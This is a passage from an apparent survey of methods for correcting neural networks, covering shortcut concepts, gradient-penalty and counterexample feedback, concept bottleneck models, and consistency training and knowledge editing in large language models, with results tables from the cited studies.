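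Wrong concepts also make the system's explanations wrong. When the car with the shortcut stops for a pedestrian, its logical explanation is that it detected a red light and that red lights require stopping. The decision is correct and the reasoning is valid, so a reader would have to look at the picture to notice the error. A saliency map for the same decision would probably highlight the pedestrian, which is much vaguer but does not name a cause that is absent. Formal verification has a similar weakness, because a proof that the car always stops for pedestrians shows only that it stops for whatever the network treats as a pedestrian.

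### Remedies and their costs

The four-digit task shows roughly how much each remedy can help. The table lists how many assignments still fit when the network is given information beyond the two original sums.

| Added information | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| All four digits must get different numbers | 36 |
| Whether the first digit in each pair is greater | 15 |
| A label for the picture of a 5 | 6 |
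| The product of each pair | 4 |
| Labels for the pictures of a 5 and a 3 | 1 |
| The product, and whether the first digit is greater | 1 |

The second row shows roughly the effect of reconstruction. A second network tries to redraw the picture from the concepts (plus details of style, such as the handwriting), which is difficult if the first network has given a 4 and a 5 the same number. Reconstruction needs no labels, but it cannot rule out assignments that merely shuffle the digits, and it makes the model larger and harder to train. For street scenes, a person or another program would also have to separate each pedestrian from the background.

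Training on several tasks works better if the tasks complement each other. In this example, four assignments give both the right sums and the right products, because neither operation depends on the order of the digits and the network can still swap 4 with 5, or 3 with 2. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly state in their overview that only the intended assignment does. The training pairs in the 2023 experiment evidently ruled out such swaps. In that experiment, LTN's concept score was 0 when it learned only sums, 78.1 when it learned only products, and 98.3 when it learned both. Training on a second task requires a second set of labels, and for many real problems nobody knows which second task would help.

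Concept labels are the most direct remedy, though they did not always work alone. These are the 2023 results for LTN on the even and odd sums:

| Added to training | F1 on labels | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Concept labels | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Reconstruction and entropy term | 97.9 | 38.1 |
| Concept labels and entropy term | 98.2 | 98.6 |
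| All three | 98.1 | 98.5 |

The entropy term encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often. It adds very little overhead, but it does not guarantee that the network learns the right concepts. The combination that worked well for LTN was also fairly good for DeepProbLog, with a concept score of 88.0, but reached only 41.5 with the semantic loss. On the driving task, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its label score from 71.4 to 68.2. A user may be reluctant to accept the lower label score, since better concepts help only when someone reuses or revises them.

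Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, and a flexible network may need labels for every combination of concepts, a number that grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Prototypes, a few labelled examples that serve as reference points for each concept, can reduce this work. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) proved that prototypes can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does, provided that the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal activity. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) proposes replacing concept labels with general knowledge about how concepts relate to one another, added as a preference during training.

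If the shortcuts cannot be removed, the network's probabilities can at least show which concepts are doubtful. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), a network should spread its probability evenly over concepts that the data cannot distinguish. Most systems cannot do this because they predict each concept independently. In the task with two bits that differ, for example, the data do not show whether a picture contains 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so the network should give each possibility a probability of 0.5. If it predicts the bits independently, with a probability of 0.5 each, it also gives 0.25 to two ones and 0.25 to two zeros, which both contradict the label. Training therefore pushes it to commit to one answer, which may be wrong.

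A method called bears avoids this by training an ensemble of networks on the same task and averaging their concept predictions. An added term in the loss encourages the networks to find different solutions. In the four-digit task, one network might assign 4 to the picture of a 4 and another might assign 3. Their disagreement shows that the training data do not determine which digit is correct, and a person can label the pictures on which the networks disagree most. Five to ten networks are usually enough, but training takes correspondingly longer. A later method, NeSyDM, trains a single network that can represent such dependencies. In tests on unfamiliar data, its concepts were at least as accurate as those of bears. Neither method removes the shortcuts by itself, and the networks in an ensemble can all agree on a wrong concept.

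The same idea could apply to revision. A user could retrain several copies of a network on the corrected rule and compare their concepts. If some copies still detect pedestrians and others do not, the rule and the data do not determine which change to make.

### Can a person catch shortcuts by querying the network?

In their 2024 article, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez instead propose that a person reason about the network in logical terms and use its satisfaction levels to check whether its concepts fit the conclusions. They expect this to bring the network's concepts closer to human ones "according to the satisfiability metric", but that metric is calculated from the concepts being checked.

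In the driving example, a user could query the network with the shortcut and find nothing wrong. The rule that it stops for red lights has a value close to 1. The rule that it stops for pedestrians does too, but only because the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, so pedestrian(x) is close to 0 on every picture and the rule is vacuously true. Asking how many pictures contain a pedestrian would reveal the problem, but not if the network had swapped the two concepts.

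A query can expose a shortcut if it uses knowledge that the original rules left out. A traffic signal does not normally show red and green together, so the rule red(x) → ¬green(x) should get a high value on pictures with one signal. The network with the shortcut will break this rule whenever a pedestrian appears near a green light. The proposal by Wagner and d'Avila Garcez works here if the user thinks of the query and has suitable pictures. It fails if the shortcut satisfies every query the user can express as well as the correct concepts do. For example, if a network swaps 0 and 1, no query about whether two bits differ can detect the swap. Somebody has to look at a picture and say that it shows a 0, which amounts to providing a concept label.

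Their own experiments are less exposed to this problem than the proposal suggests. They fitted the probes for stripes and the horse family to labelled photographs, which is a form of concept labelling. In the fairness experiments, the data include each person's gender or race and the labels supervise the output, so the rules do not depend on a concept the network had to learn on its own. The risk arises during retraining, which can change the activity that the probes read.

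A user can check for this by setting aside some of the labelled photographs and testing every probe on them after each revision, which takes only a few hundred runs of the network. If the old probe fails but a newly fitted one succeeds, the layer still represents the concept in a different form. If both fail, the layer has probably lost the concept, and a high satisfaction level for any rule that uses it is very little evidence that the network follows that rule.

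## Correcting a network through saliency maps and concept labels

Besides using labels and rules, a person can correct a network by correcting its explanation. If a saliency map highlights a hospital tag on an X-ray, the person can mark the tag as irrelevant, and further training can make the network rely on it less. A method of this kind had already existed for four years when Wagner and d'Avila Garcez wrote in 2021 that explainability methods give no ability to act on what they extract.

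### Penalising the wrong gradients

The method comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the parts of a training input that should not matter, which gives a mask A with a 1 for each marked part and a 0 everywhere else. Training then minimises

loss = label loss + λ₁ × Σ (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²

Here n runs over the inputs, d over the parts of each input (such as pixels) and k over the classes. ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and θ stands for the weights. The first term rewards correct predictions and the last penalises large weights. The middle term, which is new, calculates a gradient saliency map for each training input and penalises any saliency inside the mask.

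Suppose a two-class model adds up 0.2 × digit + 2 × swatch, where the swatch is an irrelevant grey square, and converts the total to a probability p with the same curve as a linear probe. When both inputs are 1, the probability is 0.90 and the label loss is 0.105. A model with weights of 2.2 and 0 gives the same output, so the two models have the same label loss as long as digit and swatch occur together. With two classes, the gradient in the middle term is (1 − 2p) × weight. The first model's gradient for the swatch is (1 − 1.8) × 2 = −1.6, which adds 2.56 × λ₁ to the loss. The second model has no such penalty because its swatch weight is 0, so training now favours it.

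The penalty shrinks gradients in irrelevant places but does not force them to be large in relevant places, because nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey swatch in one corner. The shade of the swatch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test, whereas the same design scored 96% on digits without swatches. With masks over the swatches, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. The method also worked on a table of medical data to which the researchers had added four irrelevant flower measurements.

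Masks for a small share of the training images can be enough to correct a network. In a test on very small coloured images, two different rules classified the images equally well. Masks for about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made the network switch from one rule to the other. Fifty masks were enough if every training batch included some of them.

The strength of the penalty is harder to set because developers normally choose such settings by accuracy on validation data, and here those data contain the same misleading cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. A value off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a far stronger penalty reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

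Another version of the method is for users who do not know what to mark. It trains one network, masks the parts of the input with the largest gradients, trains a second network that has to find other evidence, and repeats the process. An expert then picks the network with the best reasons. On the swatch images, the second network already reached normal accuracy without any human masks. This partly addresses the problem of cues that nobody suspects, although some later networks went back to using the swatches.

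### Corrections as new training examples

The gradient penalty needs a model that has gradients. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, removed this requirement with a program called CAIPI, and named the general approach explanatory interactive learning. CAIPI repeats the following steps:

1. Choose an unlabelled example, predict its label and explain the prediction with LIME.
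2. Show all three to the user. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it.
3. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part.
4. For each marked part, add a few copies of the example in which that part is different but the label is the same.
5. Retrain the model on the enlarged dataset.

For instance, if LIME highlights a grey patch in a picture of a boot, CAIPI adds pictures of the same boot with patches of other shades. The patch then no longer predicts the label, so a model that relies on it makes mistakes in training.

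On pictures of clothing with such patches, a network without corrections classified 48% of test images correctly. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, about the same as the gradient penalty. The simulated user marked the patch correctly in every training image, which is far more feedback than a person would want to give. Altering a patch is also easier than replacing the snow behind a wolf with a believable meadow.

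The model must also be able to change in response to the correction. On the small coloured images, altered copies had little effect on a classifier that used many features, because it could satisfy both rules at once. A version that favoured few features shifted clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported.

Teso and Kersting also asked 17 students to judge a simulated learner that ended up giving correct answers. When its explanations highlighted the wrong pixels, only 12% believed it had learned the right rule, compared with 35% who saw no explanations and 65% who saw correct ones. These students were much better at spotting bad reasons than the people who judged dog-breed classifiers in Adebayo and colleagues' study, but their task was easier because they already knew the right rule and each image had nine pixels.

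### Sugar beet leaves on agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the gradient penalty to a real research problem. Plant scientists had photographed sugar beet leaf discs, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. They used ordinary colour cameras and hyperspectral cameras, which record many more wavelengths, including some invisible to people. A network identified the infected leaves in the hyperspectral images with 99% accuracy, which seemed suspiciously good because some infected leaves had no visible symptoms.

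Grad-CAM maps showed that for infected samples the network relied on the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The gel did reflect light differently under infected leaves, so the cue was real, but it would be useless in a field.

A biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, so the researchers penalised gradients outside the leaf. They measured these gradients in the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses, rather than at the pixels. They had no test images without the background cue, so they made some by replacing the background with a uniform average value. The table gives balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50%.

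| Background of the test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the areas outside the leaves | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

The fall in the first row occurs because the network stopped using a cue that works in the laboratory. Anyone who judged the correction by ordinary test accuracy would reject it. The saliency maps also changed as intended, and the network now used the leaf spots it had mostly ignored before.

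The correction failed on the ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely. Schramowski and colleagues found that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range. The colour images do not contain those wavelengths, and a penalty can direct a network towards better evidence only if the images include it.

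The biologist could correct all the samples with a single decision, "ignore the background", because the outline of the leaf showed where the background was. This correction was in effect a general rule that happened to be easy to translate into masks.

### The grey cube

Some rules do not translate into masks at all. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a set of images called CLEVR-Hans to demonstrate this. The images are computer-generated scenes with several objects that differ in shape, size, colour, material and position. The smaller version has three classes:

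- Class 1 contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training and validation images the cube is always grey, but in the test images its colour is random.
- Class 2 contains a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in training, but can be metal or rubber in the test.
- Class 3 contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no misleading cue.

Each class has 3,000 training images and 750 test images. A larger version has seven classes, four of them with misleading cues.

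The researchers compared two systems. The first was an ordinary convolutional network, explained by Grad-CAM saliency maps. For every training image, a simulated user outlined the objects that mattered, and a penalty pulled the saliency map towards those outlines. The second was a neural-symbolic system. Its first part turned each image into a table with a row for each object and columns for properties such as "cube", "large" and "grey". Its second part predicted the class from that table, and integrated gradients showed how much each cell contributed. For this system, the simulated user identified the cells that mattered under the true class rules. The results table gives accuracy in per cent.

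| System | Validation, 3 classes | Test, 3 classes | Validation, 7 classes | Test, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.6 | 70.3 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary network, corrected maps | 99.7 | 70.8 | 96.1 | 89.3 |
| Neural-symbolic | 98.6 | 81.7 | 96.9 | 91.0 |
| Neural-symbolic, corrected tables | 100.0 | 91.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 |

The gap between validation and test accuracy shows how much a system depends on the misleading cues. With three classes, correcting the maps hardly narrowed this gap, although the corrected maps highlighted the right objects much more clearly. A mask has one value for each place in the picture, so it cannot separate the cube's colour from its shape. If the user marks the cube as irrelevant, the network may stop using the shape, which it needs, but if the user marks it as relevant, the network can keep using the colour. In the table, "grey" and "cube"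 are separate cells, so a user can reject one and keep the other.

This limit applies to masks but not to every correction that starts from a saliency map. A user who realises that colour is causing the error could follow CAIPI and add copies of the scenes in which the cubes have other colours. Stammer and colleagues consider such counterexamples inconvenient, and making them from photographs would require a program that can recolour objects convincingly.

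The results with seven classes are less one-sided. Correcting the maps raised test accuracy by 4.8 points, slightly more than the 4.0 points from correcting the tables. But the neural-symbolic system started with fewer errors, so correcting its tables removed a larger share of them (44%, against 31% for the maps). Stammer and colleagues suggest that the cues matter less in the larger version because single objects, such as a large grey cube, also appear in pictures of other classes.

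The neural-symbolic system also had more information in this comparison. Its first part had already learned the properties from labelled scenes, which probably accounts for much of its 11-point lead before any correction. Its user also supplied the complete solution, whereas the outlines only showed which objects to look at. Anyone who knows the class rules and has a reliable table could write a short program instead of training a network. When Stammer and colleagues gave the second part an error-free table, its test accuracy after correction was nearly perfect, so most of the remaining errors came from misrecognising the objects.

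A further experiment was closer to what a real user might do. The only feedback was that grey should never matter for any class, and the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues enforced this on the "grey" column. Test accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Because the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The results varied a good deal between training runs, but the correction evidently made the network substantially worse on classes it had already classified well.

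CLEVR-Hans gives good evidence that corrections work better on named properties than on regions when the misleading cue is a property such as colour. It gives less evidence about logic, because the neural-symbolic system uses integrated gradients for its explanations and a gradient penalty for its training, both of which came from conventional explanation research. It differs from conventional methods mainly in applying these techniques to a table of concepts.

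### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model also has a layer of named concepts, but usually no logic. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the standard form, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020:

class scores = W_F × W_C × φ(x)

An ordinary network computes the features φ(x) of a picture x. The matrix W_C turns them into one value for each concept, and the matrix W_F turns the concept values into class scores.

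A person can intervene by overwriting a concept value and running only the last step again. Suppose the zebra score is 3 × stripes + 1 × horse-like and the horse score is 2 × horse-like. For a zebra in deep shade, the model gives 0.2 for stripes and 0.9 for horse-like. The zebra score is 1.5 and the horse score is 1.8, so the model predicts a horse. If a person sees the stripes and sets the stripes value to 1, the zebra score rises to 3.9 and the model correctly predicts a zebra.

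This kind of intervention does not change the weights, so the model will make the same mistake on the next shaded zebra. It is still useful when an expert reviews every case, as a doctor might. A lasting change requires training the concept layer on the corrected values or editing W_F. Editing W_F is close to what the eye doctor in the study by Kim and colleagues wanted, since lowering one number in it would make the aneurysm count less towards grade 1.

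Both kinds of correction assume that each concept value measures only the concept it is named after. This assumption fails in concept leakage, where the last layer uses extra information in the exact values. For example, a stripe value of 0.62 instead of 0.64 might help to identify the background. In *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, Ilyas, Mehta and Ge (2026) prevent this by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1. Rounding can lower accuracy. In one comparison on bird photographs, a model with yes-or-no concepts was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for an ordinary bottleneck model.

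A large concept layer can also fail to constrain the model. If there are as many concepts as features, a random W_C almost always has an inverse. Training can then produce W_F = W × W_C⁻¹, where W is the classifier of an ordinary network, so that W_F × W_C = W. The model is then as accurate as the ordinary network, but its concept names are meaningless, and overwriting "stripes" changes the scores arbitrarily. Shi and colleagues therefore drop the final layer and match the concepts in the picture directly against concepts computed from the class name. Their model is built on CLIP, which is unrestricted. Its accuracy was 3.9% lower on average than CLIP's after training for a particular dataset, and 9.8% lower without such training.

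### How much one corrected concept helps

The comparison on birds comes from *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025), which adds logic to a concept bottleneck model. The model joins concepts in pairs with logical operations such as "and", "if ... then" and "exactly one of the two", and predicts the class from the results. It classified 81.1% of the birds correctly.

To measure the effect of a correction, the researchers replace the most misleading concept in a picture with its true value and record how much the probability of the correct class rises. The average rise was 0.21 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.36 for the best of the other models without logic, and 0.52 for the researchers' own model, which uses logic. Each logical operation involves two concepts, so they corrected one operation in their model and two concepts in the others. The gain per corrected concept is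 therefore about 0.26 with logic and 0.11 in the ordinary model. The average covers only pictures that are classified correctly after the correction, so a model in which corrections seldom work could still score well. In a separate test, the researchers corrected randomly chosen concepts in misclassified pictures, and the model with logic had the highest success rate.

One of their examples suggests why logic makes corrections more powerful. An arctic fox has either white or brown fur, but not both. The model computes "exactly one of a and b" as a + b − 2ab. If it scores a white fox 0.9 for white fur and mistakenly 0.8 for brown, the result is 0.26. Correcting the brown score to 0 raises the result to 0.9. Users' mistakes also do more harm, since wrongly setting the brown score to 1 lowers the result to 0.1.

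### Suppressing a component

A user can also change the activity of units inside a network. A program can hold a unit that responds to snow at zero whenever the network runs, or strengthen a unit that responds to something useful. Bau and colleagues used this technique to remove trees from generated pictures. *X-SYS* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemanticLens, software that lets a user search a vision-language model for components related to a concept and then steer their activity. The paper is about how to build such tools, including how to record which version of a model produced which explanation, rather than how well steering repairs a classifier.

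A concept often involves many units at once, in which case the program can remove a direction instead of a unit:

new activity = old activity − (old activity · v) × v

where v is the direction of the concept's linear probe. In the earlier example of a layer with two units, the activities were 2.0 and 0.5 and v was (0.83, −0.55). Removing the direction changes the activities to about 0.85 and 1.27, and the value of stripe(x) falls from 0.80 to 0.35, which is the probe's output when the layer contains no evidence either way.

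Suppressing a concept takes almost no computation and applies to every later picture, and the user can undo it at any time. But Shi and colleagues point out that a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so suppressing "snow" might also suppress something the network needs. Suppression also removes the network's main cue without teaching it a new one, so the network can use only what it had already learned. For the original sugar beet network, that may not have been much. The corrected network learned to use the leaf spots because it trained further without the agar.

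### Effort, reach and mistakes

| Correction | What the person provides | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Outlines of irrelevant regions, often for many images | The network, after retraining |
| Counterexample | Marked parts and a way to alter them | The network, after retraining |
| Concept value | The true value for one image | One prediction |
| Component | The component and a strength | All predictions until someone undoes it |
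| Rule about concepts | One statement, plus labels to learn the concepts | Every case the rule covers |

The last row appears to involve the least work, but only once someone has supplied the concepts. The first part of the CLEVR-Hans system needed scenes in which every object was labelled for shape, size, colour and material. Such labels come with computer-generated images but not with photographs. For a single cue in a fixed place, such as a hospital tag, masks are probably less work. Concepts become more worthwhile when a user expects to make many corrections with the same vocabulary.

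*Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) compared the effects of single corrections and general rules more directly. A simulated robot built toy trucks from unfamiliar parts while a simulated teacher corrected its mistakes. In one condition, the teacher only named the parts. In another, the robot also remembered individual corrections of the form "use this one instead of that one". In a third, the teacher named the parts and stated the rule the robot had broken, such as that dump trucks have a dumper. Over 30 series of 40 tasks, remembering individual corrections did not reliably improve on names alone, but the rules clearly reduced mistakes.

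The robot recognised parts about equally well in all three conditions, so the benefit came from the program that planned the assembly, which could apply a new rule immediately. The rules did not change the visual features. The individual corrections were also a weak baseline, because the robot stored each one in its most specific form without generalising. Park and colleagues suggest deriving general rules from such cases as a next step.

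A correction that affects many predictions does more harm when it is wrong. A wrong rule affects every case it covers, while a wrong concept value spoils only one prediction. A wrong counterexample adds false information to the training data. If the biologist had marked the leaf spots as irrelevant, CAIPI would have produced pictures of leaves without spots and labelled them as infected. Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight when the user may be unreliable. Ross and colleagues made their penalty soft for a similar reason, so that a network can still use a masked region if the labels strongly support it.

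In the small coloured images, the four corners were enough to determine the class. Masking everything else let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples instead of almost 10,000. Masking the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough for the network to learn the harder rule. In most of these experiments, the feedback came from a simulated user who knew the right answer. Schramowski and colleagues list the effect of wrong feedback as an open question, and add that even scientific experts do not always know the right reasons for a prediction.

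## Revising the knowledge of large language models

A user needed only a handful of concepts, such as stripes and the horse family, to correct an image classifier. A large language model learns to predict the next word in a text and can then answer questions on almost any subject, so there is no agreed list of concepts to start from. Billions of weights contribute to its answer about any one fact, and the same weights affect its other answers. Correcting one fact can also require correcting others. If a country elects a new president, the answer to "Who is the first lady?" usually changes too, and a user who corrects only the president leaves the model with inconsistent answers.

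The predicate stripe(x) required a probe and labelled photographs, but a user can simply ask a language model "Is an albatross a bird?" and take the probability of the answer "yes" as a truth value. Researchers often call such answers the model's beliefs, meaning only that the model tends to answer that way. The answers can contradict each other. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) found that Llama-2-70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

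### Extraction at this scale

D'Avila Garcez calls extracting knowledge from models of this size "a daunting task, if not impossible". He thinks networks that learn from both images and text are more promising because each can help explain the other, though he considers this a major challenge too.

His alternative is to extract partial descriptions from small parts of a network during training. Someone would measure the fidelity of each description, ask what-if questions about it, and intervene before training continues. He cites a convolutional network for medical images as an example of this kind of intervention. He reports no test on a language model and does not explain how to choose the parts. The proposal also requires access to the training run, which outside users of the leading commercial models do not have.

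### Training on constraints

Calanzone and colleagues skip extraction and train a language model on rules that people already accept. Their loss, known as the semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's answers satisfy a rule. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.3 to "a daffodil is mortal", and the rule is that flowers are mortal. Only one combination breaks the rule, a flower that is not mortal. The probabilities of the other three add up to

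0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37

so the loss is −log 0.37 ≈ 0.99.

For this rule, the Reichenbach implication in Logic Tensor Networks also gives 0.37. The two methods differ when a fact occurs more than once in a formula. The semantic loss always gives "If a daffodil is mortal, then it is mortal" a probability of 1, while the product formulas can give it a lower value. The semantic loss is also the same for all logically equivalent versions of a constraint.

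It shares the raven problem, because the model can lower the loss by becoming less certain that a daffodil is a flower. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) acknowledge in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, an earlier version of the work, that this can make a model less accurate. They fix this by adding the known fact to the rule. Only "flower and mortal" then satisfies the rule, with a probability of 0.27, and training raises the probabilities of both "flower" and "mortal".

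The facts and rules come from BeliefBank, which has 1,072 facts about 7 entities for training, 12,636 facts about 85 entities for testing, and 2,224 general implications. In the first experiment, a small model with 770 million weights satisfied 83% of the implications whose condition it accepted. Adding an external solver raised this to 91%, and training with the semantic loss raised it to 99%. Ordinary training on the same facts lowered it to 72%, because about 90% of the facts were false and the model learned to answer "false" to almost everything. The rules were most useful when facts were scarce. When ordinary training could use 75% of all the training facts, it reached 98%, the same as the semantic loss.

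The second experiment used larger models. In the table, "Negation" is the share of statements for which the model gives opposite answers to the statement and its negation. The average covers six measures, three of which are not shown.

| Model | Facts (F1) | Implications | Negation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary training | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
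| Llama-2-7B, implication rules | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B, implication and negation rules | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-70B, no further training | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

On average, the small model trained on both kinds of rule was much more consistent than one ten times its size. When trained only on implications (third row), however, the small model gave the same answer to almost every statement and its negation. A model that agreed with everything would score 1 for implications and 0 for negation, so a high implication score alone is weak evidence of consistency.

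This also weakens the evidence that consistency carries over to new subjects. The trained models broke fewer implications on EntailmentBank, a set of short scientific arguments, but every statement in that test is true, so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. On a third dataset, average consistency rose from 0.53 to 0.65, but consistency on reversed implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

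Calanzone and colleagues conclude that the training did not harm fluency, although the perplexity of Llama-2-7B, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52.3 to 62.2. They also note that the results depend on the wording of the questions, that a user has to know the constraints in advance, and that wrong rules could damage the model. The largest model they trained has 8 billion weights. Their experiments show that training can make a model more consistent, but because the rules were general truths, they do not test whether a user can overturn a particular belief the model already holds.

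### Repairing beliefs outside the model

An older approach leaves the model unchanged and repairs its answers afterwards. The original BeliefBank system (2021) stored a model's answers and used a solver to resolve contradictions, based on rules that people supplied. ConCoRD (2022), the external solver in the first experiment above, instead used a second model to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) introduced REFLEX, in which the language model produces the rules as well as the answers.

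REFLEX turns each possible answer to a question into a statement, prompts the model for reasons that would imply it, then prompts for reasons for those reasons. It also prompts the model to classify each statement, and each rule connecting reasons to a statement, as true or false, and records the model's confidence. A solver then looks for the way to remove the contradictions that minimizes the total confidence of the classifications it overrules.

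In one of the paper's examples, the model rejected the statement "heating ice will leave a puddle". Yet it accepted two premises, that heating ice melts it and that melting ice results in a puddle, and the rule that these premises imply the rejected statement. If its confidence were 0.6 in the rejection, 0.9 in each premise and 0.8 in the rule, the solver would change the rejected answer to "true", because the rejection has the lowest confidence. If the confidence in the rule were only 0.3, the solver would discard the rule instead.

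On three sets of questions, REFLEX raised consistency from 86–88% to about 96%, but accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. The gain in consistency is unsurprising, since the solver is designed to remove contradictions, but the accuracy results show that a more consistent set of beliefs isn't necessarily more accurate. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers and attributed about 30% to a missing rule and another 30% to false beliefs that the solver failed to correct. Some rules were also bad, such as one that led from the premises that some people don't mind not moving for an hour and that breathing is a kind of movement to the conclusion that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

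The model's weights stay the same, so it can make the same mistake on the next question. Kassner and colleagues suggest keeping the belief graph from one question to the next and using the repaired beliefs to update the model. Calanzone and colleagues suggest a similar approach, using their loss to train the model. This would come close to a neural-symbolic cycle for language models, but both groups leave it to future work.

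### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a fact by calculating new values for a small part of the weights. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the standard method, which treats certain layers as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, enters the layer, and the weight matrix W turns it into a value, W × k. For "The president of the United States is", the key is the activity at the word "States". The program finds a value v that would make the model output the new name, then changes W to minimise

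λ₁ × (error on new keys and values) + λ₂ × (error on old keys and values)

In the two 8-billion-weight models that they tested, the edits affect five layers.

The formula has no term for the consequences of the new fact. In the main example from *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a model may still name Jill Biden as first lady after an edit that makes Donald Trump president. If the old facts to preserve include the first lady's name, the formula even preserves the outdated answer.

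ChainEdit uses rules to add the missing consequences of an edit. It derives candidate rules from frequent patterns in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompts the language model to identify which ones hold generally. One rule is that the first lady is the president's spouse. When a user changes the president, ChainEdit queries the model for the new president's spouse and edits the president and first lady together. After editing with a method called MEMIT, Llama-3-8B answered 18.6% of questions about logical consequences correctly, and adding ChainEdit raised this to 58.7%. The success rate for the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, though it was 98.2% with a variant of MEMIT.

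The gain probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere, since Dong and colleagues collected rules for the same kinds of relation that the benchmark tests. If the model outputs the wrong spouse, ChainEdit also writes that mistake into the weights. A rule doesn't always determine which fact should change. If a user edits the model to make two people siblings, either one's father could become the father of both, so Dong and colleagues leave that choice to the user or to another program.

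Other recent methods that edit without rules score similarly low. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits about well-known people and things. AlphaEdit, a leading editing method, got 21% of the logical consequences right, and the paper's own method got 26%. Both scored zero on one test of combining the new fact with others. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that edit weights average below 50% on such tests, although larger models do better.

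### Thousands of edits

A user who regularly corrects a model needs the edits to accumulate without damaging it. Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits one at a time. The editing methods MEMIT, which does not account for earlier edits, and AlphaEdit, which is designed to preserve them, both failed after about 2,000 edits, and the models' general language ability also collapsed. Making all the edits at once did not cause this.

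Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the weights can drift. Their proven upper bound on the size of the weights grows linearly with the number of edits if each edit ignores the earlier ones, grows logarithmically if the method protects earlier edits, and stays constant if the method solves for all the edits together. They therefore derived an update that, after every new edit, gives the same weights as solving for all the edits so far. The table shows their results, in per cent, for Qwen3-8B on CounterFact, a standard set of false facts.

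| Edits | New fact given | New fact given when reworded | Unrelated answers preserved | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

Liu and colleagues describe performance as high on all the editing measures, but the fourth column contradicts this. Taken literally, it means about nine in ten answers to unrelated prompts changed. The score was already 11.3% after 1,000 edits, so either most of the damage happened early or the measure is extremely strict. The general knowledge score hardly fell, which suggests the model remained usable. On a second dataset, the model preserved 37% of its answers to unrelated prompts after 10,000 edits.

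How many edits a model can tolerate depends heavily on the test. *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples in which Llama-3-8B still states both early and recent edited facts correctly after 20,000 edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests whether a model can use edited facts while following instructions, and a similar model's score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

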